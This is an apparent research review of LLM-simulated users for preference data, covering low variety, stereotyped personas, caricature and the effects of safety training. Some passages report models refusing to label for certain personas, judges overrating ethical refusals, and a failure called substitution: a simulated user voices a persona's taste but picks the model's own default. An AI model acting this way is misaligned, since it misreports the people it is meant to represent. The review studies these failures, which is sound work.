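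In surveys and experiments, simulated people often give less varied answers than real people, even when their profiles are very long. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each simulated person their human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The simulated answers still varied less than the human ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed four survey datasets. The typical spread of simulated answers was 49–63% of the human spread in three of them and 99% in the fourth, from a 2016 election survey.

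### Does more detail keep personas apart?

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether adding detail to personas makes them differ more from one another. They started with personas that stated only age and gender, then added details such as education, decision style and background. At each step, every persona answered the same questions about topics such as advertising and website design. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations during each persona's answers to get one point per persona, then measured the distances between the points.

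In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 for personas with only age and gender to 5.90 for the richest ones. Personas from Nemotron, a widely used public collection in which each persona has 22 attributes, were 5.25 apart on average. The researchers concluded that longer prompts and different wording couldn't fully explain the decline.

Two personas could have similar activations and still pick different responses, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also looked at behaviour. They tested whether the demographic groups that disagree most among real people also disagree most when simulated, using political opinions, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites. The correlations were weak or negative, reaching -0.37 for GPT-4o on websites. In a separate test of marketing and user behaviour, personas with only age and gender predicted people's responses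 with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for ones written by experts.

Kuric and colleagues also found no benefit from detail. When they replaced the description of the audience with featureless personas, the simulated votes differed significantly from the human ones in 46% of choices, compared with 44% with the description. But they tested this only in batch simulation, so the result doesn't show how detail would affect users simulated one at a time. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), a study of how people perceive photographs of city scenes, five runs without a persona matched human ratings at least as well as about 1,194 persona-based ratings of each image.

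### Does agreement follow the model or the persona?

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, using labels for what tutors do in transcripts, such as giving a hint or praising a student. Four models each labelled 825 tutor messages three times, once as each of two real experts, with personas based on the experts' doctoral theses, and once with no persona. The labels depended more on the model than on the persona. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 between labels from the same model with different personas, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same persona.

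In the published counts, the two experts initially disagreed on 336 of the 825 messages (41%), while GPT-4o's imitations of them disagreed on 110 (13%), about a third as often. This gap probably overstates the problem for preference data, because the labels have written definitions and a thesis may contain little about how its author would apply them.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, reached a similar conclusion for consumer choices, though their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. They asked models to spread probabilities over 300 destination airports for a traveller, and used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, to measure how much the results changed. Adding a persona produced a divergence of 0.13, and changing the persona's age produced one of 0.33. Switching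 between three sizes of Llama produced divergences of 0.36 to 0.50.

But the difference between the two larger Llama models (0.36) is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of age. Switching model sizes within the Qwen and Mistral families changed the distribution by only 0.14 to 0.28, in a smaller test with one departure airport. Huang and colleagues also had no human choices to compare with, so they can't say which model was closest to real travellers.

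*Stable Personas* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. The researchers varied how strongly each persona had a certain trait, then measured that trait in simulated conversations and self-reports. The persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of model for less than 3%. This fits the other results if personas mainly affect what they explicitly describe, such as Ruth's wish for short answers.

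### Why do simulated users agree so much?

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is one likely cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether models could pick answers at random in given proportions. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 attempts. The researchers then used five such targets to compare small open models before and after instruction tuning. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the proportions to be right.

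| Model | Error before tuning | Error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training, the error rose from 0.24 before tuning to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference optimization and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The error had already risen before preference optimization, so preference tuning can't explain the whole increase. Mistral's tuned model also did much worse than its untuned one, although Mistral's public description mentions no RLHF.

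These results don't directly show that tuning makes personas alike, because following instructions to answer at random isn't the same as expressing a person's preference. But tuning could easily have that effect. If it tripled both d and s in the strong-default example, each user would pick A at least 98% of the time, even though the persona would be just as strong relative to the default.

The preference data used in tuning may add to the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour responses that an untuned model would already be likely to produce, even when the alternative is equally correct. Even a reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would favour typical text. But the paper's experiments include models whose output was more varied than the target, so fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety.

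A different explanation is that the generator defaults to the answer that seems most reasonable for anyone. Özkan tested this with 16 scenarios, some with a single sensible answer and others that depended on trade-offs or taste. The share of votes for the top answer was higher in scenarios with one sensible answer (a correlation of 0.55). But 92% of the runs about taste or identity collapsed too, and 96% of the characters chose the same option in a question about food.

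In Özkan's flight-booking test, a model strongly favored the cheapest flight, and personas changed its choices only a little. The model booked a flight from Istanbul to Berlin on behalf of 60 characters and chose the cheapest option for 80% of them. It paid extra for comfort when booking for 7% of the middle-income characters and 32% of the high-income ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but most high-income characters still got the cheapest flight.

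A strong default does the most harm on pairs where people's tastes differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared how language models, reward models and model judges rated AI responses with average human ratings. The ratings matched less closely for responses on which human annotators disagreed.

The third explanation, that profiles contain too little relevant information, has some support. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models with personas predicted survey answers better when those answers varied widely than when they varied little. Models without personas generally did better when answers varied little. This suggests that personas help most on questions where people disagree, although one German survey was an exception for the Llama models.

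But missing information can't be the only cause. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' personas became more alike as they gained attributes, and Ahn and colleagues showed that a simple statistical model can get more from the same survey records than a language model does. The most plausible account combines all three explanations, with tuning and obvious answers strengthening the default and irrelevant profile details doing little to strengthen the persona.

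### Remedies and what they lose

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, but changing it has little effect. Özkan found that simulated survey answers had about half the spread of human answers at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. Kuric and colleagues saw no significant change when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2, though they tested this only in batch simulation.

Varying the prompt can bring simulated users' answers closer to those of real people. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 US opinion-survey questions as 100 different personas, and compared the pooled answers with the real ones. The average error fell from 0.46 to 0.36 when they randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety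 wasn't only noise.

This remedy makes personalization harder, because a persona's answer now depends partly on which version of the prompt it received. As with the position bias in PRISM-X, a stable label for Ruth requires combining her answers to several versions, which removes much of the variety that the random prompts added. The same procedure therefore can't easily produce both a realistic population and a stable label for each person.

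In distribution elicitation, a researcher asks the model once what share of people would choose A and what share would choose B, instead of having 100 personas each choose. In Jang and colleagues' study, this reduced the error on the same survey questions from 0.46 to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the model's stated distributions were least accurate, their error was lower than that of the pooled personas (0.34 against 0.49).

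A model might correctly estimate that 70% of people prefer A, but training a personalized reward model requires knowing which people do. Özkan proposes assigning the answers to individual characters, using both the overall distribution and each character's profile. This preserves the overall proportions and needs only one model call per scenario, but how accurately it matches answers to characters still depends on the information in their profiles.

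Stated distributions also tend to be too even. In three model families, Özkan found that the spread rose from 40–56% of the human spread to 126–137% when the models stated a distribution. A mathematical correction that kept the average answer fixed reduced it to 111% in one test. The distributions may also come partly from memorized data. The model's stated result for the national election was very accurate, but the real result was well known before its training ended. Huang and colleagues' models gave different distributions for the same question, so the answer also depends on which model a researcher uses.

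A compromise is to ask the simulating model for a distribution for each persona, such as how many of 100 people who fit Ruth's profile would pick A. In the strong-default example, the answers would be 92 for one user and 82 for the other. A reward model could learn from that difference, which is lost if we record only "A" for both. But this assumes that the simulating model can estimate how a profile changes the odds, and Özkan's results are much weaker for subgroups than for the whole population.

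Researchers can also train a model judge on real disagreement. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes model judges to predict the full distribution of human judgments on a pair of AI responses, instead of a single winner. *Diverging Preferences* similarly trains reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. These models were considerably better than standard reward models at identifying the pairs on which people disagree. Both methods need judgments from real people, which simulated users were supposed to replace. They also predict how much people will disagree, but not who will take which side.

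Using several models to simulate users would also add disagreement, since labels tend to vary with the model that produces them. He, Zhou and colleagues chose a panel of six models from different developers partly for this reason, and used disagreements within the panel to find messages that needed an expert's attention. In preference data, the added disagreement is harder to interpret. If Ruth picks A when one model simulates her and B when another does, we learn that the models differ, but this gives us no reason to think that real people would split the same way.

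## Are the simulated preferences stereotyped or exaggerated?

Simulated users can avoid collapse and still misrepresent people, because their disagreements may depend on group membership much more than real people's do. In this invented example, equal numbers of older adults and students choose between a short answer and a long one.

| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults who prefer the short answer | 60% | 95% |
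| Students who prefer the short answer | 45% | 10% |
| Gap between the groups | 15 points | 85 points |
| Chance that two older adults disagree | 48% | 10% |
| Chance that two students disagree | 50% | 18% |
| Everyone who prefers the short answer | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The real groups overlap heavily, but the simulated ones barely do. The simulation exaggerates the difference between the groups and understates the differences within each one. Group membership explains about 2% of the variance in the real choices and 72% in the simulated ones. A test for collapse across all users would miss both errors because the overall vote is the same in the two columns.

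### How a group label takes over

Simulated preferences can be stereotyped when a single trait in the profile decides a choice it has little to do with. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's views on immigration. GPT-4's answer focused on "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A generator that does this might have a simulated blind user prefer whichever response mentions accessibility, even if the question was about tax.

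The generator may also fill gaps in the profile with whatever is typical of the group. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models do this. It gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, typically an occupation and a hobby or two, and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model then checked every claim about the user against the three facts. On average, 41.6% of the claims lacked adequate support. The rate ranged from 27% to 59% across tasks and was highest for imaginative ones, such as describing the apartment, where a model can hardly avoid inventing something.

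Only about a quarter of the unsupported claims were stereotypes, meaning that the model had filled a gap with what is typical of a demographic group or occupation. The rest had no evident basis. So gap-filling doesn't always exaggerate group differences, and it makes simulated users more alike if the generator invents much the same details for everyone.

### Profiles with unusual combinations

If a profile contains a trait that is rare in the person's group, we can see whether the generator follows the trait or the group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, used Pew Research survey data to build personas, each pairing one demographic label with one opinion. They called a persona incongruous if people with that label were less likely than others to hold that opinion. One example is a political liberal who supports more military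 spending.

Seven models wrote statements from each persona's point of view, 50 for each prompt. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one, and its judgements agreed well with human ones on a sample of 1,200 statements (kappa 0.81). The table shows the share of statements that supported the persona's opinion, which Liu and colleagues call steerability.

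| Topic | Expected combination | Unusual combination | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The average gap is 9.7 points. For unusual political personas, about a quarter of the statements supported the opposite view, even though the prompt stated the opinion outright and the model only had to express it.

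GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable model, almost always expressed the persona's opinion on race and gender, even for unusual personas. But its statements for any one persona were so similar that they represented a single type of person. Their average distance in meaning was 0.19, compared with 0.35 to 0.54 for the other six models.

These models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models are surely better at following an explicit statement in a profile, but few profiles contain a statement about the choice being simulated.

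### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as text that is recognizably about a certain kind of person and exaggerates what sets that person apart. Its measure compares three sets of texts from the same model: those written as the persona on a topic, those written as an unspecified "person" on that topic, and those written as the persona with no topic given.

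A classifier first tries to tell the persona's texts from the unspecified person's. If it can't, the persona has had no visible effect and there is no caricature. The researchers then find the words that distinguish the persona without a topic from the topic without a persona, and use them to define an axis running from topic to persona. If s is a set of texts' average similarity to the persona end of this axis, the exaggeration score is

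(s(persona, topic) - s(person, topic)) / (s(persona, no topic) - s(person, topic))

A score of 0 means the text reads like anyone's on that topic, and a score of 1 means it reads as if the persona had been given no topic. For example, in one post that GPT-4 simulated about computers and electronics, a nonbinary user wrote mainly about identity.

The classifier could identify every persona better than chance. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health than for specific questions. A specific question presumably gives the model more to write about besides the persona, so broad prompts may be a poor choice for preference data.

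Cheng and colleagues' score uses no human writing, so it can't measure how much a simulated group differs from the real one. It can also miss stereotypes. For example, GPT-4's simulated women had low scores, but one of them, when given no set topic, was enthusiastic about a new vacuum cleaner.

Caricature in conversation also varies by model. The copies in PRISM-X repeated their profiles far more than people would, but in *EVAL4SIM*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) found this less of a problem with some newer open models. They tested how easily a search system could match a conversation to the persona behind it. For Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, the results were within 3% of those for human conversations that were also based on short personas. This shows that the two models reveal their traits about as openly as people do, though the traits could still affect their choices in the wrong way.

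### Groups as outsiders imagine them

Wang and colleagues compared simulated answers from four language models with answers from 3,200 people covering 16 identities in the United States. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers tested whether the models' answers were closer to the group's own or to the outsiders' imitations.

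Wang and colleagues tested four models with six measures of similarity, which gives 24 comparisons per identity for each question. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. They suggest that this comes from the training text, because writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group is often by someone outside it.

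On nearly every measure, the models' answers were also less varied than those of the group's members. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal in annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers. Some preference labels probably resemble annotation, such as a choice between two explanations of a spreadsheet formula, while others are closer to the opinion questions, such as a choice between two answers about God or abortion. On the opinion questions, the models' answers for several groups again sounded like those of outsiders.

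### Recent evidence on judgements

It is very hard to find studies that directly test whether simulated choices between AI responses are stereotyped or exaggerated. Such a test would need many human choices from each of several groups and simulated choices on the same pairs of responses. It would then compare how much the groups differ, and how much members of each group disagree, in the human and simulated data. The nearest recent evidence comes from Occhipinti and colleagues, whose models rated texts instead of choosing between responses.

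They measured how far each real group's ratings were from the overall human average, and how far naming that group in a profile moved the models' ratings. Each gap below is one group's figure minus another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated figures are for instruction-tuned models.

| What they rated | Black minus White: people | Black minus White: simulated | Women minus men: people | Women minus men: simulated |
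|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.070 | 0.106 | -0.003 | 0.043 |
| Intimacy | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Politeness | 0.029 | -0.048 | -0.004 | -0.011 |

On offensiveness, the models made the racial gap about 50% too large and produced a gender gap that hardly existed among people. On intimacy, they got the racial gap roughly right and halved the gender gap. On politeness, they reversed the racial gap. Shrinking every simulated difference by the same factor therefore wouldn't correct these errors, because only some of them are exaggerations.

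One of their examples shows both problems. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that criticized male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. The two groups gave the same average rating, but the men stayed near the middle of the scale, while the women's ratings ran from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" when given a woman's profile and 12% when given a man's. Eight people are far too few to establish what men and women think, but the example shows how a model can favor a single opinion for a group whose members disagree.

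### Do richer profiles help?

More detail can make a simulation worse if a language model makes the detail up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models and compared four levels of invention:

- **Census only:** age, sex, race and state, sampled from real population data.
- **Objective details:** a model adds facts such as income and occupation from fixed categories.
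- **Subjective details:** a model adds open-ended traits such as politics and leisure, using a template based on PERSONA's method.
- **Free description:** a model writes a life sketch around the census facts.

The personas then voted in simulated US presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, those based only on census data came closest to the real 2024 result. Each addition of model-written material moved the vote further left, until the Democrat won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, although the real results were probably in the training data.

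Personas with more invented detail were also more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so the shift is not necessarily an error. The likely cause is that the longer profiles were more positive in tone, with frequent words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and few signs of hardship.

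The invented details push everyone in the same direction, which can hide a real difference between groups. This distortion is different from the one in the opening table. In PERSONA-style data, the bias enters before anyone compares two responses, so even a judge that followed the persona perfectly would reproduce it.

Real details are more promising, though a generator may make little use of them. Peng and colleagues compared digital twins built from hundreds of a person's real answers with twins given only 14 demographic facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of twins differed by 0.132 on average, while the detailed twins differed from the real people by 0.252. Outputs of one model tend to be similar anyway, but the detailed twins differed more from twins with no profile (0.175) than from the demographic twins. The extra answers helped rank people relative to one another, raising the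 average correlation with their real answers from 0.145 to 0.197.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence that real detail can help. In the 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated 1,052 US adults who had each completed surveys and a two-hour interview. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the ones they were testing.

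| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers that match the person's | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 70% | 87% | 100% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The last row directly measures exaggeration. Liberals and conservatives simulated from demographics alone split into opposing camps much more neatly than real ones did. Adding the interviews and surveys removed 60% of the excess. It also made the simulated users more like individuals, since their answers matched the real person's 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched those of a simulation built from a few demographic facts.

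*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) builds personas from real answers to 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. These personas matched the answers of demographic groups better than the alternatives did at every group size, and the advantage was especially clear for small groups.

### Would it help to drop demographics or use people's own words?

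If researchers only want varied responses, it seems they should leave race and gender out of the profiles. Wang and colleagues found that random personas with details such as a pet's name or a favourite meal gave GPT-4's answers at least as much variety as demographic labels did. For Black men and women, replacing the label with a distinctive name also moved the answers closer to those that group members gave themselves, with a few exceptions.

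But models can stereotype users without seeing a protected attribute. Sun and colleagues' models were mostly given jobs and hobbies, and still produced stereotyped claims. A profile that describes Ruth as a nurse gives a generator enough information to stereotype her without mentioning that she is a woman. Nor is a judge neutral when it has no demographic information. Every instruction-tuned model in Occhipinti and colleagues' study matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones before it received any profile. Removing race from a Black user's profile can therefore replace a stereotype with a default that fits White users better.

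Basing simulations on people's own words is a better approach, but how well it works depends on how much they say. Park and colleagues also tested simulations based on a short paragraph that each participant had written about themselves. These matched 59.7% of survey answers, no better than simulations based on demographics alone. They agreed with a demographic stereotype of the person 15.6 points more often than with the person's own answers. The PRISM-X copies also predicted individuals poorly, even though they included participants' own statements of their values.

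The interviews seem to help because of the information in them, not their phrasing. A simulation based on interviews alone was right 69.4% of the time, and replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered this only to 68.7%. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered it to 67.1%, so a shorter interview might be enough. But these results all concern survey answers, and an interview about someone's childhood and politics might reveal much less about whether they want long or short AI responses.

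### What happens to an atypical user

Suppose we train a personalized reward model on the simulated labels in the opening table. A large minority of the real older adults, 40%, like long answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, real labels would make the short answer's reward for older adults 0.41 higher than the long answer's, whereas the simulated labels make it 2.94 higher.

Both models would initially give this person the short answer. If the person has asked for more detail before, and this adds 1.5 points to the long answer's score, the model trained on real labels then scores the long answer 1.09 points higher than the short one. The model trained on simulated labels still scores the short answer 1.44 points higher, so the user has to contradict the stereotype much more strongly before the system adapts.

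The 1.5 points may also be optimistic. If the generator sometimes ignores an unusual preference stated in a profile, as Liu and colleagues' models did with unusual opinions, its labels will train the reward model to give such statements little weight.

Atypical users are also common. In the Pew data, Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The share of people who differ from their group in some way grows with the number of preferences considered. If someone has an 80% chance of agreeing with their group's majority on each of ten unrelated choices, they have only an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten.

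Testing a reward model on more simulated labels would not reveal this damage. A model that gives older adults the short answer and students the long one would correctly predict 92.5% of the simulated labels but only 57.5% of the real people's preferences in the table. Every real person it got wrong would be someone whose preference differs from their group's majority.

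## Can safety-trained models voice preferences they were trained against?

Some atypical users like responses that safety training discourages. Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and avoid offensive or reckless text, and nearly every chatbot used as a generator has had it. Many of the tastes that conflict with it are harmless. Suppose an invented profile describes Colin, a retired roofer who loves crude jokes and hates being warned about things. He asks for a toast for his brother's 50th birthday. Colin would pick response A, which is full of crude jokes about his brother's age, over response B, which is affectionate and clean.

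A generator playing Colin might refuse to answer for him, which leaves no label. It might make him milder, so that he enjoys a bit of cheek but finds A too much. Or it might write, in Colin's voice, that nothing beats a filthy joke, and then pick B because B is its own default preference. We can call this last failure substitution.

Researchers can easily count refusals, and they can detect softening by comparing a simulated user's messages with real ones. Substitution is much harder to detect, because a preference dataset may keep only the request, the two responses and the label. The label "B" is plausible, since the real Colin might want a clean toast if his grandmother is coming. The generator's explanation, if researchers keep it, also sounds like Colin. They can find the error only by comparing many such labels with the choices of real people who share his taste.

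### Refusals depend mostly on the model

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 open-weight models how a described person would label a text, which is close to what a persona-conditioned judge does. Each of the 15 personas had a single trait, such as "a Muslim person". On average, the models refused 14.7% of the time when rating how offensive a text was, 5.6% when rating politeness, and 1.4% when deciding whether one sentence followed from another.

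The choice of model affected refusal rates most. Llama 2 13B, from 2023, refused 87% of the offensiveness questions, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. But newer models didn't always refuse less often. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of these questions with a persona and almost none without one, while an earlier Gemma model of similar size refused 0.2% with a persona.

Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged over models and tasks, they were 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.3% for a man. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) links refusals to personas that people see as less socially desirable, but the high rate for White personas doesn't fit that explanation well. Perhaps any mention of race makes a refusal more likely. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found different refusal rates even for personas with similar meanings,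 so refusals could remove one simulated user from a dataset and leave a nearly identical one in.

Some stronger models still refuse. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. They then gave each model one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%, while GPT-5 and five other Claude models never refused. The two models that refused may have been reacting to the requests, a few of which were clearly harmful, rather than to the people's views.

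A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee faithful labels, since a model that no longer refuses may give its own answer instead.

### Simulated users are milder than real ones

Simulated customers are more polite than real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained a politeness marker such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real users'. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users also hedged more, while real users were more direct and emotional, especially about failed deliveries or bad service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated users made fewer accusations.

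If simulated users are too polite to complain about a bad response, they could distort preference labels in pipelines such as PersonaGym, which treats silence as satisfaction. Better instructions can help a little. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling simulated users to limit their politeness reduced the mismatch for some of the groups the simulation had represented worst.

### What fictional villains reveal

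*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic study of how models play unpleasant people, uses 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor, then continued the story. A language model then listed everything that was out of character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is 5, minus half the sum of these ratings, minus a tenth of the highest rating, plus 0.15 for each of the character's turns in the dialogue.

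| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.62 |

Most of the decline comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as cruelty. Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were the most heavily penalized villain traits. Models often replaced scheming with open anger. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits between two manipulative rulers into a shouting match. Chatbot Arena rank didn't predict skill at playing villains. GLM-4.6 had the best villain score (2.96), though several of the models it beat ranked higher there.

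Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible, but their main comparisons don't include models without it. The results for individual traits don't all fit that explanation either. Loyalty in moral paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruelty in villains (3.33). The grader was also a language model, so its scores may reflect mistaken assumptions about how a villain behaves.

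*SimBench* (2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made models better at simulating people's answers to questions on which most people agree, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions tuning made the simulations worse. Instruction tuning covers much more than safety, so these results don't isolate the effect of safety training.

The villain study is weak evidence of how often a generator would misjudge Colin's preferences. Liking crude jokes doesn't make him selfish or cruel, and holding an unpopular opinion isn't a moral failing. Writing a convincing manipulator also takes skill, while labelling a preference only requires recognizing which of two responses someone would like, so a model could be bad at writing villains but good at labelling. However, a model may depart from its usual behaviour more easily in a clearly fictional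 scene than when asked to judge responses as an ordinary person would. The drop for egoists is the most relevant result because many real users want advice that puts their own interests first.

### Personas fade in long conversations

A model simulating a user may not stay in character. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds and answered the same test questions at ten points. At the start, models playing a character refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than they did without a character. As the conversations went on, their refusal rate for harmful requests rose toward the rate without a character. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, but only in conversations where the user mostly interviewed the character.

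Other behaviour drifted the same way. The models' personality test scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the model with no character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a model in character from the same model out of character. Personas faded faster when the user made ordinary requests, taken from PRISM, than in interviews. Larger models kept their personas better, but not completely.

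A generator that labels hundreds of pairs in one long conversation might therefore drift toward its default preferences, which is a reason to start a new conversation for each pair. This is an inference, because the characters in the study played the assistant and never chose between two responses.

### Signs of substitution

A substituted label follows the generator's default preferences, so it matters how far these are from people's preferences. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared Chatbot Arena users' votes with the choices of two model judges on about 50,000 response pairs. Ethical refusals, which decline a request as harmful or wrong rather than for lack of ability or information, won 8% of their comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama 3 70B judged. Users declared far more ties than the model judges did, so a comparison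 that leaves ties out is fairer.

| Share of wins, ties excluded | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The judges favoured technical refusals about as much as people did, but favoured ethical refusals much more. They weren't given personas, and both models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show that a current model would fail to play Colin. But a generator that fell back on this default would favour ethical refusals more than most people do, and far more than someone who hates being warned. Dong and colleagues' test of persona-conditioned judges couldn't have detected this, because they removed refusals from the PRISM pairs.

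Some evidence also suggests that models can describe a person correctly and then act differently. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found that models' predictions of what a person would do in a simulation of trust differed systematically from what the models did when playing that person. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that poker-playing models' actions reliably matched their stated conclusions, but those conclusions followed less reliably from their reasoning. The paper conjectures that a model in a social simulation could express its persona faithfully while a generic, cautious default drives its actions. That would be substitution, but the poker experiments didn't test it.

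A simulated user can also break character to be accurate. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT model playing a user sometimes corrected the position that the user was supposed to hold. A second GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users.

No published study seems to have directly tested whether simulated users with tastes like Colin's make the same choices as real people with those tastes. The closest is He and colleagues' study of harmlessness judgements, where accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 37.5% to 56.5%. But it used no written personas and didn't select annotators for tastes that conflict with safety training.

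A direct test would have people who love crude humour and people who dislike it judge the same pairs of responses, then measure how accurately simulated users predict each group's choices. Averaging across the two groups could hide low accuracy for the people who love it.

### The same users go missing each time

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users share Colin's taste. On pairs like the two toasts, they pick the crude response 85% of the time, and everyone else picks it 20% of the time. If substitution makes the simulated versions of these 100 users choose like everyone else, the crude response's overall share falls only from 26.5% to 20%, but its share among the 100 is 65 points too low. A check for collapse would still find plenty of variety, because the simulated users can still disagree about length, formatting, religion and politics.

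Researchers can't fix this error by generating more labels, because the labels aren't missing at random and every new one repeats it. A second generator may not help either if its developers trained it to avoid the same things. Refusals are easier to deal with because researchers can publish the number of refusals for each persona instead of quietly discarding them.

### Which preferences should the data include?

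A reward model doesn't have to satisfy every preference. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people scenarios with either an innocent or a malicious reason for a request. People preferred full answers in both cases, so a reward model trained only to match their preferences would reward help with malicious plans. A simulated user that doesn't express a preference for such help leaves out data that most developers wouldn't want to act on.

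A model can also be careful without refusing, by giving general information and no actionable detail. Zheng and colleagues found that such answers caused less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. The six reward models they tested undervalued these answers, and labels from a generator biased towards refusals could make this worse.

Colin's jokes, blunt answers without warnings, and lawful but unpopular political or religious views are a different matter. Liu and colleagues' models already had trouble sticking to unusual political opinions. If these preferences disappear from the data, a personalized system will work worst for people whose tastes are rare. No one has openly decided to exclude these preferences. Which ones the generator will voice depends on how a company trained it, and can change when researchers switch to another model.

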